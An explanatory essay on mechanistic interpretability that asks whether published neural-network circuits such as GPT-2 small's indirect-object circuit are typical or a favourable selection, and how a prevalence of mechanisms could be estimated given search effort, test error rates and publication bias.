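# Are the mechanisms found in neural networks typical or selected?

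## What counts as finding a mechanism, and why might the known cases mislead?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computation inside a trained neural network from the numbers inside it. They have published detailed accounts of how particular networks do particular things, such as continuing a repeated sequence, comparing two numbers or choosing the right name to end a sentence. They chose these cases themselves and mostly published what worked, so it is unclear whether such mechanisms are typical of trained networks or a favourable selection.

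### Inside a language model

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which combines the outputs of earlier units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network's outputs fit the training data, and after that the weights stay fixed. An activation is the number a unit outputs for a given input, so activations change with the input. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all of these numbers, but it is hard to work out what steps the calculation follows, because the designers specify how the network learns and not what it learns.

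A language model is a network that takes a text, cut into words or pieces of words (tokens), and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. Researchers call these scores logits; the higher a token's logit, the more probable the token. Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each position in the text has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

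new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An attention head moves information from one position to another. At each position, it forms a query, compares it with the keys at that position and every earlier one, and turns the matches into shares that sum to one. It then mixes information from those positions in those proportions, transforms it, and copies the result to the current position. A head "attends" to a word when that word's position gets a large share. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) runs after the heads and processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that appears throughout this literature, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads.

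Single neurons and single attention heads make poor units of explanation because both tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence for this. Many researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents by a unit or, more often, by a direction among its activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds the causal condition that raising or lowering the feature must change the network's behaviour in the way the feature's label implies.

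To find candidate features, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the activations at one place in the model as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Training penalises errors in the approximation, and also penalises the total activity of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict an MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) uses transcoders because a feature usually combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it hard to trace a computation through an MLP in detail.

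A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use the word for any sparse subset that recovers a substantial fraction of the whole network's performance on a task, and they warn against taking one such subset for the only one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates finding the subset from a later phase, in which researchers give each extracted part an explanation that a person can follow. From here on, "mechanism" means both the parts that produce a behaviour and the steps by which they produce it.

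### Testing a claimed part

Researchers test proposed mechanisms by interfering with the network. In ablation, they remove a part's activation, or replace it with something uninformative, and measure how the output changes. The crudest version sets the activation to zero. Later parts may rely on the signal's average level, so many researchers substitute that average instead (mean ablation).

Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one part's activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that part carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location,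 so the test cannot identify the parts that handle those shared features.

The direction of patching matters too. Putting a good activation into a spoiled run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a spoiled activation into a good run tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it. If either of two parts can do a job alone, spoiling one leaves the behaviour unchanged, so a researcher who tests parts only by spoiling them one at a time will miss both.

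Even a large drop in performance after an intervention may fit several accounts of what the affected part does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance, which an intervention can establish directly, from causal role, the operation that the part performs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly counts the evidence as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples held back from the search.

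The usual measure of a whole circuit is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces what the full network does. To test it, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the circuit's score with the full network's.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should end with "Mary", the indirect object. The sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The main measure was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of them.

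A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads do roughly this. The table lists the seven classes of heads as they apply to the example sentence. The counts for duplicate token and induction heads include three heads with a less distinct version of the pattern.

| Class of head | Number | What the heads do |
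| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
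| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Supply the name when researchers ablate the regular name movers |

Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its activation with the one from a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change affect the logits only along the direct route, a technique they named path patching. A few late heads stood out, and the three that helped most attended mainly to the indirect object. The researchers hypothesized that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, they fed names through the weights that determine what each head writes. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an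 average head.

The best evidence of what a component does, rather than just that it matters, concerns the S-inhibition heads. These heads might pass on which name is repeated, or where that name first occurs. Wang and colleagues constructed sentences that reversed or scrambled one of these signals and kept the other intact, then patched in the heads' activations from those sentences. Both signals mattered, but position had more than twice the effect of identity. Reversing both moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

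The account also yielded the prediction that an extra mention of Mary would cause errors, because the circuit is supposed to work by detecting repetition. The model preferred the wrong name in 23 percent of sentences with an extra mention of Mary, compared with 0.4 percent of those with an extra mention of John. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

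When they replaced the output of all heads outside the circuit with averages, 87 percent of the logit difference survived. That is a good score, but the MLPs ran untouched in every experiment, and the model could no longer do the task when all the MLPs after the first were ablated. So the figure measures how well 26 heads do with the help of a dozen MLPs whose contribution nobody had described. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, also came close to the full model's score, so faithfulness alone could not show which circuit was the fuller account.

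Ablating all three name movers unexpectedly reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over. This led Wang and colleagues to a harsher test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checked whether the two still agreed. The circuit and the model differed little when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class. But the circuit failed when they searched for the worst case, which turned up sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and they left out some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

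### From one case to networks in general

Even with these gaps, the work supports the claim that at least one network processes sentences of a certain form through a mechanism that a person can largely follow. The claim is limited to those sentences because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, patching results apply only to the prompts used to produce them.

A prevalence claim concerns a share. It states how much of some defined population, whether of networks, behaviours or parts, has a mechanism that meets a stated standard. One success cannot settle that, however thorough the work behind it. Imagine a team that studies one behaviour and explains it, and another team that tries fifty, gives up on forty-nine and writes up the last. The two papers could match down to the final decimal, and they would support the same existence claim equally well. Their bearing on prevalence would be very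 different, and a reader could not tell which was which without knowing how each team picked its case and what else it tried. (The forty-nine failures would not prove that there was nothing to find, either. The team's methods might have missed it.)

Published work often lacks this information. Barez and colleagues list "cherry-picking" among the field's problems, meaning that researchers present results on selected examples or on capabilities where a method does well, and may leave out negative results and coverage statistics. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) raises the same worry about research confined to toy models and small fragments of larger ones. Neither paper counts how often this happens. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour, but that estimate covers only behaviours for which someone found a circuit. Wang and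 colleagues say they chose their task partly because it admits an interpretable algorithm.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) takes its strongest evidence from induction heads and indirect object identification, and concludes that neural networks contain structured mechanisms which researchers can reverse-engineer "at least in some cases". That qualification applies only to the reverse-engineering, so the paper makes an unqualified claim about what networks contain, based on the same few cases. Wang and colleagues compare their circuit to a model organism in biology and expect what they found in it to occur more widely. They may well be right, but their first look at another model gave mixed results. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family, a small set of heads again acted directly on the output, but some of them did not attend to the two names.

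"Typical" also needs a definition, since it has at least three readings here. One is typical of a network's behaviours, in which case the question is how many of the things GPT-2 small does could be explained as well as this one. Counting them would require a rule for where one behaviour ends and the next begins, and that boundary is not obvious even for this task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy in its own run of the task on the same model, well below the 99.3 percent that Wang and colleagues measured, so what counts as doing the task depends a good deal on the set-up.

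A claim can instead be about a network's parts. The circuit includes 26 of the network's 144 heads, which Wang and colleagues selected for their effect on one task, so they are not a representative sample of heads. The other 118 may have clear functions in other tasks, or no function that a person could state. A head's role in one task may also differ from its usual role. The induction heads in this circuit supply a pointer to a position, whereas earlier research had described such heads as predicting that a repeated sequence will continue. And if heads are poor units of analysis, as Sharkey and colleagues argue, the share of parts with a clear function will depend on how researchers divide the network.

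The claim may instead be about networks trained in the same way. Training begins from random numbers, so a second run with the same design and data but a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices) gives different weights. Wang and colleagues analyzed a network from a single run. Whether another run would produce "the same" mechanism depends on how detailed the description of the mechanism is. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, cites some work in which the high-level mechanism stayed consistent while the neurons involved varied, and other work in which the high-level mechanism also varied.

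Evidence for one reading is not evidence for the others. Every retrained copy of GPT-2 small might use name movers and S-inhibition heads to pick out the indirect object, yet this could still be one of very few behaviours in those copies that anyone can explain. Or nearly every behaviour might have a mechanism researchers can follow in each copy, but the mechanisms might differ between copies, so a researcher would have to start again with each new network.

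## What would a rate of success measure, and how could it be estimated?

A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Both numbers depend on decisions a researcher makes before examining a network: which population the attempts come from, what counts as one attempt, what standard a mechanism must meet, and how long to search before giving up. Two teams that decide differently can report very different rates for the same model without either having made a mistake.

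### Population and unit

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a single model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and asks what a representative sample of such models would look like, a question to which the field has no clear answer. Companies and laboratories trained the available models for commercial or research reasons, so these models are not a representative sample of those that could exist. Trott's own experiment uses a population small enough to list. It consists of 36 networks from Pythia, a family of open language models, with nine training runs at each of four sizes, each run using a different seed. A success rate over these networks would have a clear meaning, but it would apply only to small Pythia models.

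Behaviours are harder to list than networks, and nobody has an inventory of what GPT-2 small can do. A researcher could still sample at random by drawing passages from ordinary text and treating each next-token prediction as a behaviour to explain. But this would weight the result towards whatever is common in text, so predicting "of" after "in front" might count hundreds of times and handling indirect objects once or twice.

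The unit counted matters as much as the population. For example, *Estimated Prevalence of Caprine Paratuberculosis in Boer Goat Herds in Missouri, USA* calculates separate infection rates for all the goats tested, for the goats within each herd, and for the herds. A large share of herds can be infected even when only a small share of goats are.

The success rate for the indirect object circuit also depends on what is counted. It is one out of one if we count tasks, but 18 percent if we count attention heads, because Wang and colleagues gave a role to 26 of 144. The result is mixed if we count prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reran the circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that it matched the full model on average but not on many individual sentences, where some scores were far too high and others far too low.

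### The standard, as a yes or no

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, ran a set of statistical tests on six circuits from earlier papers. Two came from tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from written programs, so the correct circuits were known. The other four, found in trained models, were the indirect object circuit, a circuit for continuing a repeated sequence (induction), one for filling in variable names in Python documentation, and one that GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

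Both compiled circuits passed all three strict tests, which is some evidence that the tests measure the right thing. The four found circuits did much worse, though how much worse varied by test.

| Test | What a circuit must do to pass | Found circuits that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence (strict) | Outscore the full model about as often as the full model outscores it | 0 of 4 |
| Independence (strict) | Leave behind, when removed, a network whose scores are unrelated to the full model's | 1 of 4 |
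| Minimality (strict) | Contain no connection that it could lose without a noticeable effect | 2 of 4 |
| Partial necessity, against the whole model | Do more damage when removed than a random circuit of the same size | 3 of 4 |
| Partial necessity, against the remainder | Do more damage when removed than a random circuit drawn from outside it | 4 of 4 |

The success rate of the same four circuits can range from zero to 100 percent, depending on how success is defined. The induction circuit passed two strict tests and the documentation circuit passed one, and both came from toy models. The two circuits from GPT-2 small passed none of the strict tests. Shi and colleagues could delete about half the connections in the circuit that handles years, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

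Neither end of that range should count as correct. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test if the test detects no fault, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often faulty circuits would pass. Fewer would pass with a larger set of prompts. In the easiest test, with one common way of replacing activations, removing the candidate circuit from GPT-2 small did more damage than removing the entire model, so the replacement values must have caused part of the damage.

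A demanding standard might also require that repeated searches find the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, made 100 new sets of prompts by sampling with replacement from an original set, and ran an automated circuit search on each. They compared the circuits in pairs, dividing the number of connections that two circuits shared by the number that appeared in either. The average over three models and three tasks was 0.56, below the 0.8 that they tentatively propose as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their searches used fast approximations to patching, so slower searches might give more stable results, but they also found that the exact effect of a single connection varied a lot between prompts.

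### The standard, as a share explained

Instead of passing or failing a circuit, a researcher can report how much of the behaviour it accounts for. The 87 percent that Wang and colleagues gave for their circuit is a figure of this kind:

share explained = (logit difference of the circuit alone / logit difference of the full model) × 100

This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it isn't an ordinary share. It exceeds 100 when the circuit alone scores the right name above the wrong one by a wider margin than the full model does, and it falls below zero when the circuit scores the wrong name higher.

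Miller and colleagues got scores above and below that range for the indirect object circuit by changing details of the test. The score rose when they cut individual connections between parts instead of replacing a part's whole output. It fell when they took replacement activations from single sentences instead of an average, and again when they ablated at every position in the sentence. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave a much higher score than averaging the logit differences first. The version of the test that best matched what Wang and colleagues had claimed gave a median well over 100 percent. Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same, so the percentages in those papers are not on a common scale.

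Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different questions. Setting activations to zero destroys the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to include the parts that supply it. Replacing activations with averages from similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next. Miller and colleagues conclude that defining a task requires specifying the ablation as well as the prompts.

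Other researchers report the share of *loss* explained. Loss is the penalty that training is meant to reduce, and it is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability. The full model's loss counts as 100 percent, and the loss after scrambling the relevant activations counts as 0 percent. A poor explanation can score well on this scale. Suppose the loss is 0 for the full model, 4 after scrambling, and 0.6 for a program that ignores the input and always gives the same probabilities. An explanation that leaves a loss of 1 has recovered 75 percent, yet it predicts worse than the program that ignores the input.

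An average of such shares also measures something different from a yes-or-no rate. The average is 60 percent whether researchers explain six of ten behaviours completely and the other four not at all, or explain 60 percent of each. In the second case, they may not have a complete mechanism for any of the ten. The worked example below uses a yes-or-no standard because only that gives a prevalence.

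### An invented population

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a list contains 1,000 of a model's behaviours, and 300 of them (30 percent) have a compact mechanism by some agreed standard. Researchers inspect all 1,000. When there is a mechanism, they find it half the time, so the sensitivity is 0.5. When there is none, they still report one 5 percent of the time, so the false-positive rate is 0.05.

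| | Mechanism exists | No mechanism | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers report a find | 150 | 35 | 185 |
| Researchers report no find | 150 | 665 | 815 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The apparent rate is 18.5 percent, below the true rate of 30 percent, because the 150 missed mechanisms outnumber the 35 false ones. About one in five of the mechanisms found is false.

Now suppose the researchers publish 90 percent of their finds and 10 percent of their failures. The literature then contains about 167 finds and 82 failures, an apparent success rate of 67 percent. A reader who estimated the rate from the published results alone would put it at more than twice its true value.

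The published success rate also depends only weakly on how many behaviours have a compact mechanism. If none of the 1,000 behaviours had one, the same researchers would still mistakenly identify 50. They would publish 45 of these along with 95 failures, so the published success rate would be 32 percent.

### Correcting for imperfect inspection

Epidemiologists have the same problem with diagnostic tests, which miss some infected people and flag some healthy ones. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of people with a disease, and gave a correction. The correction uses specificity, the probability that the test is negative when there is no disease, which is one minus the false-positive rate, or 0.95 in the example.

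Positive results come from two groups, those with the disease and those without, so

apparent rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives

apparent rate = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for the prevalence gives the correction:

prevalence = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

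The numerator is the apparent rate minus the false-positive rate. The denominator is the chance of a positive result when the disease is present minus the chance when it is absent. With the invented numbers, the result is (0.185 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.135 / 0.45 = 0.30, which is the true rate.

The correction only works on the complete set of attempts. Applied to the published rate of 67 percent, it gives a prevalence of 138 percent. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a result below zero or above 100 percent means the observed rate could not have come from a test with the assumed error rates. Here the cause is the publication filter. A reader who knew that researchers published 90 percent of finds and 10 percent of failures could correct for the filter first, but authors do not usually say how many failures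 they left out. A less extreme filter would give a wrong answer below 100 percent, and the reader could not tell from the result that it was wrong.

The correction also needs error rates that hold for the cases under study, and these are hard to measure precisely. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 people known to have HIV and wrongly flagged one of 32 known not to. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4 percent, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with almost no HIV or with several times the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating the specificity from only 32 people.

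### What a failure to find can show

A failed search is evidence against a mechanism only to the extent that the search would have succeeded if the mechanism existed. In the invented population, a behaviour picked at random has a 30 percent chance of having a mechanism. With a sensitivity of 0.5, a failed inspection lowers that chance to 150 in 815, or 18 percent. With a sensitivity of 0.1, it would lower the chance only to 29 percent.

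The same holds for whole surveys. Suppose a team inspects 100 randomly chosen behaviours, finds nothing, and never makes a false report. The data rule out, at the usual 95 percent level, a rate of *finds* above about 3 percent. To get a limit on the rate of mechanisms, the team has to divide by the sensitivity. The limit is about 6 percent if inspection finds half of the mechanisms and about 30 percent if it finds a tenth. If it finds one in fifty, the survey can't rule out that every behaviour has a mechanism.

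Having some finds does not help much either. If the apparent rate is again 18.5 percent and the specificity 0.95, but the sensitivity is unknown, the prevalence could be anywhere from 14 percent (with perfect sensitivity) to 100 percent (with a sensitivity of 0.185). If the specificity is unknown too, the prevalence could be zero, since a false-positive rate of 18.5 percent would produce all the finds.

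Sensitivity is also the error rate that ordinary research is least likely to reveal. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, notes that doctors usually apply the confirming test only to people who have already tested positive. Interpretability researchers have a similar incentive. They run further experiments on a circuit they have found, which may expose a false one, but an abandoned behaviour seldom gets a second and better inspection. (Later experiments with known answers give some idea of both error rates for particular methods.)

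### Effort

Sensitivity depends on how long people look. Suppose, again as an invention, that the time needed to find an existing mechanism follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 hours. This means that a searcher who has not yet succeeded always has the same chance of succeeding in the next hour, roughly 5 percent. The share of existing mechanisms found within *t* hours is then

1 − e^(−t/20)

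A team that spends 5 hours per behaviour finds 22 percent of the mechanisms that exist, and a team that spends 40 hours finds 86 percent. The sensitivity of 0.5 in the example corresponds to just under 14 hours. If 30 percent of behaviours have a mechanism and the false-positive rate stays at 5 percent, the 5-hour team will report mechanisms for 10 percent of behaviours and the 40-hour team for 29 percent. The false-positive rate may also rise with the budget, because a team with more time can try more hypotheses until one fits by chance.

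The exponential curve is convenient, but real searches may not follow it, because some mechanisms could be easy to find and others very hard. If half of them take 5 hours on average and the other half take 100, a team with a 5-hour budget would find 34 percent, which is higher than before, but with a 40-hour budget it would find only 66 percent. A team that extrapolated from its quick successes would expect to find nearly every mechanism within a week.

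Published figures on effort are scarce. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, reported in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits its method revealed, even for prompts of only tens of words. This figure excludes the time spent on prompts where the method showed nothing useful, so a mean search time based on it would be too short.

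### A study that would measure the rate

A team that wanted a usable rate would first define its population, such as all the next-token predictions that a given model gets right with high confidence in a fixed collection of text. Before looking inside the model, the team would also set the standard for success, including the method of ablation and the score that counts as a pass. It would then choose cases at random, because researchers who pick "varied" or "representative" tasks by hand tend to pick ones that already seem likely to have a mechanism.

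The team would spend up to 15 hours on each case and record when it found each mechanism. It would log an unfinished search as "not found in 15 hours" rather than "no mechanism". These records would show how fast the success rate was still rising when time ran out.

One person would search for mechanisms, and another would score the proposed ones. The scorer would read a written account of each mechanism and test its predictions on prompts the searcher had not used, without knowing who had done the work or how promising the case had seemed. Some cases would be controls with known answers, which neither person could tell from the rest. Results on networks with a planted mechanism would be used to estimate the procedure's sensitivity, and results on networks or behaviours known to lack one would be used to estimate its false-positive rate.

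Good controls are hard to make. The compiled transformers that Shi and colleagues used have an exact correct circuit in principle, but Miller and colleagues showed that even there the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. One of these networks calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x, and one of its connections carries only information about position. Setting that connection to zero breaks the calculation, but replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, since the positions are the same. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit and had marked down three automated search methods for missing it. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit to match the type of ablation, and had all three methods score connections instead of whole parts, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

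Compiled networks are also tiny and tidy, so inspection probably works better on them than on trained ones, which would bias the correction. If researchers found 90 percent of the planted mechanisms but only 50 percent of the natural ones, using the 90 percent rate to correct the apparent rate of 18.5 percent would give a prevalence of 16 percent instead of the true 30. Planting mechanisms inside large trained networks would make the comparison fairer, but planted mechanisms might not be as well hidden as those that training produced.

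Even a perfectly run study would have sampling error. If a team finds mechanisms in 25 of 100 random draws, the 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, runs from 17.5 to 34.3 percent. For 5 in 20, the same observed rate, it runs from 11 to 47 percent. These intervals assume independent draws. A hundred prompts built from one template, or a hundred heads from one network, provide less information about prompts or networks in general than a hundred independent draws would.

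The intervals also describe the rate of finds, not the prevalence of mechanisms. If the sensitivity is known to be 0.5 and the specificity 0.95, the correction turns 25 finds in 100 draws into a prevalence of 44 percent, with a range of 28 to 65 percent. Suppose the team had instead estimated those error rates from 40 controls, 20 with a planted mechanism and 20 without. If it found 10 of the planted mechanisms and reported a mechanism in one of the 20 controls without one, Rogan and Gladen's variance formula would widen the range to about 13 to 75 percent. At 15 hours a case, the 100 draws and 40 controls could take 2,100 hours, more than a year of one person's work.

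Finally, the team would have to report every attempt, including those it later judged to be badly posed. Dropping 30 of the 75 failures for that reason would raise the success rate from 25 to 36 percent, which is outside the estimate's uncertainty interval.

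## How do cases come to be chosen, pursued and published?

Researchers usually pick a behaviour that looks manageable rather than drawing one at random, work on it until they understand it or run out of time, and then decide whether they have enough to write up. Behaviours without a clear mechanism can drop out at each stage, and researchers don't usually log every failure.

### Choosing a target

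Sharkey and colleagues call the first problem "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. They say researchers deliberately picked tasks that were simple to define and study, which "gives a misleading impression" of how hard it would be to find a circuit for an arbitrary task. They add that attempts to study arbitrary circuits have been less successful, though they cite only one such attempt.

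A task is convenient for circuit research if it has a one-word answer, an obvious wrong answer to compare with the right one, and a template that produces thousands of similar prompts. Indirect object identification has all three. Summarising a report is closer to what people use language models for, but it has none of these features.

Even a task chosen for convenience can cover fewer cases than its name suggests. Stephen Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, complains that much of the field's progress has come from cherry-picked models and tasks. He has also tested GPT-2 small on a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob about Charlie's birthday and Bob then gives somebody a present. The model correctly chose Charlie. The 26-head account doesn't explain this answer, because a mechanism that rules out repeated names would have chosen Alice, whose name appears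 only once before the blank, over Charlie, whose name appears twice.

Wang and colleagues wanted to get away from easy cases. They wrote that most earlier work either explained simple behaviours in small models or described complicated behaviours in larger ones in broad terms. Their task has since become a standard test case. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) uses four tasks with circuits that researchers found in trained models: indirect objects, later years and acronyms in GPT-2 small, and Python documentation in a four-layer model. Shi and colleagues had tested three of these four circuits in 2024.

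Reusing a task makes a new method easier to judge, because its results can be compared with an earlier answer. But ten papers on the indirect object circuit still cover only one case. Researchers also reuse models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 small because researchers have studied it so much, but warns that the model may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data.

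Nobody seems to have published a count of the models and tasks that the literature covers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* recorded the architecture, technique and model scale for each source it reviewed, which is some of the data needed for such a count. But it included only sources whose methods gave "actionable insights" into a model's internal mechanisms, so a tally of them would show where researchers had succeeded and omit their failed attempts.

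### Training networks that are easier to read

Researchers who train their own networks can also choose conditions that favour a clean result. For example, they can use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step unless fitting the data offsets the shrinkage. A network can fit its training examples by storing each answer separately or by learning a rule that covers them all. If the rule needs less total weight, weight decay gradually favours it, provided that training goes on long enough. The best-known small example is a transformer that learned to add numbers as on a clock face. Its training used weight decay and continued long after the network had fitted its examples. If training had stopped early, the network would mostly have memorised them. Large language models are usually trained with weight decay too, but seldom on the same data thousands of times.

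A more drastic method is to force most of the weights to be zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network cannot easily spread one concept over many neurons.

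The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it to a fixed standard while every other part was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted text about equally well. That comparison averages over all 20 tasks, so it does not depend on picking the best ones afterwards.

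A small circuit may still be hard to understand, and there is less evidence on this point. Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand for three tasks, which they chose because the tasks seemed simple. The table gives their accounts of the circuits. Its third column counts the connections between each circuit's parts and the rest of the network, which roughly indicates how hard the circuit would be to find without knowing the task.

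| Task | Proposed steps | Connections | How sure the researchers are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close a string with the matching quotation mark | One neuron detects quotation marks and another tells single from double; a later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type | 41 | "Confident" |
| Close a flat or a nested list | One head averages an open-bracket signal over the text; a later head turns the average into a yes or no | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the account | "Reasonably confident" |
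| Recall whether a variable is a set or a string | One head copies the variable's name to the place that fixes its type; a later head looks up the name and fetches the type | 100 | They "believe" it |

The second account passed a good test. If the model averages a bracket signal over the whole text, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as flat. This happened in both the full network and the extracted circuit. Long lists also caused the error in dense models of similar ability, which is some evidence that those models count brackets in a similar way, although two different mechanisms could both fail on long lists.

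The researchers' confidence fell from one circuit to the next, even though the networks were built to be legible and the tasks were picked for simplicity. It is not known how well people would understand the circuits for the other 17 tasks.

Sparse training also changes what there is to find. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights have a meaning that a person can state. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models did, far more than in dense ones. If that holds up, the prevalence of mechanisms depends on how people train a network, and no single figure applies to all neural networks. People rarely train networks this way. Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and they do not expect sparse models to reach the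 frontier. They hope that the two kinds of model share circuit patterns, so that sparse models could be a guide to dense ones, but this is still a conjecture with some early support.

### How long people keep trying

Few papers report how long the work took. Gao and colleagues spent roughly one researcher-day on each of their three circuits, but only after an algorithm had reduced the network to a handful of parts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Its leader, Neel Nanda, says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he did not learn much in the first half of that year.

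Abandoned attempts leave even less trace. Casper set two public puzzles in which people had to work out what a small network had learned. One pair of researchers solved both, the second with reservations, and several others wrote to him that they were stuck. Without those messages, only the two successful attempts would be known.

Nanda's team now decides in advance when to stop an exploratory project. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, announced that the team had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead work on problems that bear on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and judge progress by "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for the real goal. An exploratory project gets about two weeks, and the team drops it if it shows no promise by then. The team advises anyone who wants more time to take at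 most one extension.

This is sensible for a team with many ideas and limited time, but it makes slow successes rarer. In the previous section's invented example, the harder half of all mechanisms need 100 hours of searching on average, so one person working two 40-hour weeks would miss 45 percent of that half. Not everyone works to such a limit. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which the DeepMind researchers praise for its exploratory work, supported a project on the "assistant" character of language models that ran for a month or two without a clear goal before finding anything. Under a strict two-week rule, the project might have counted as a failure.

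The new policy also changes which projects begin. The DeepMind team holds work on toy models and tiny language models, such as GPT-2 small, to a higher standard because the quirks of these models may not carry over to current ones. This moves research away from the most heavily studied models. But the team also looks for problems that it can study on today's models and where its skills give it an advantage, so it still selects for tractability, though now among more important problems.

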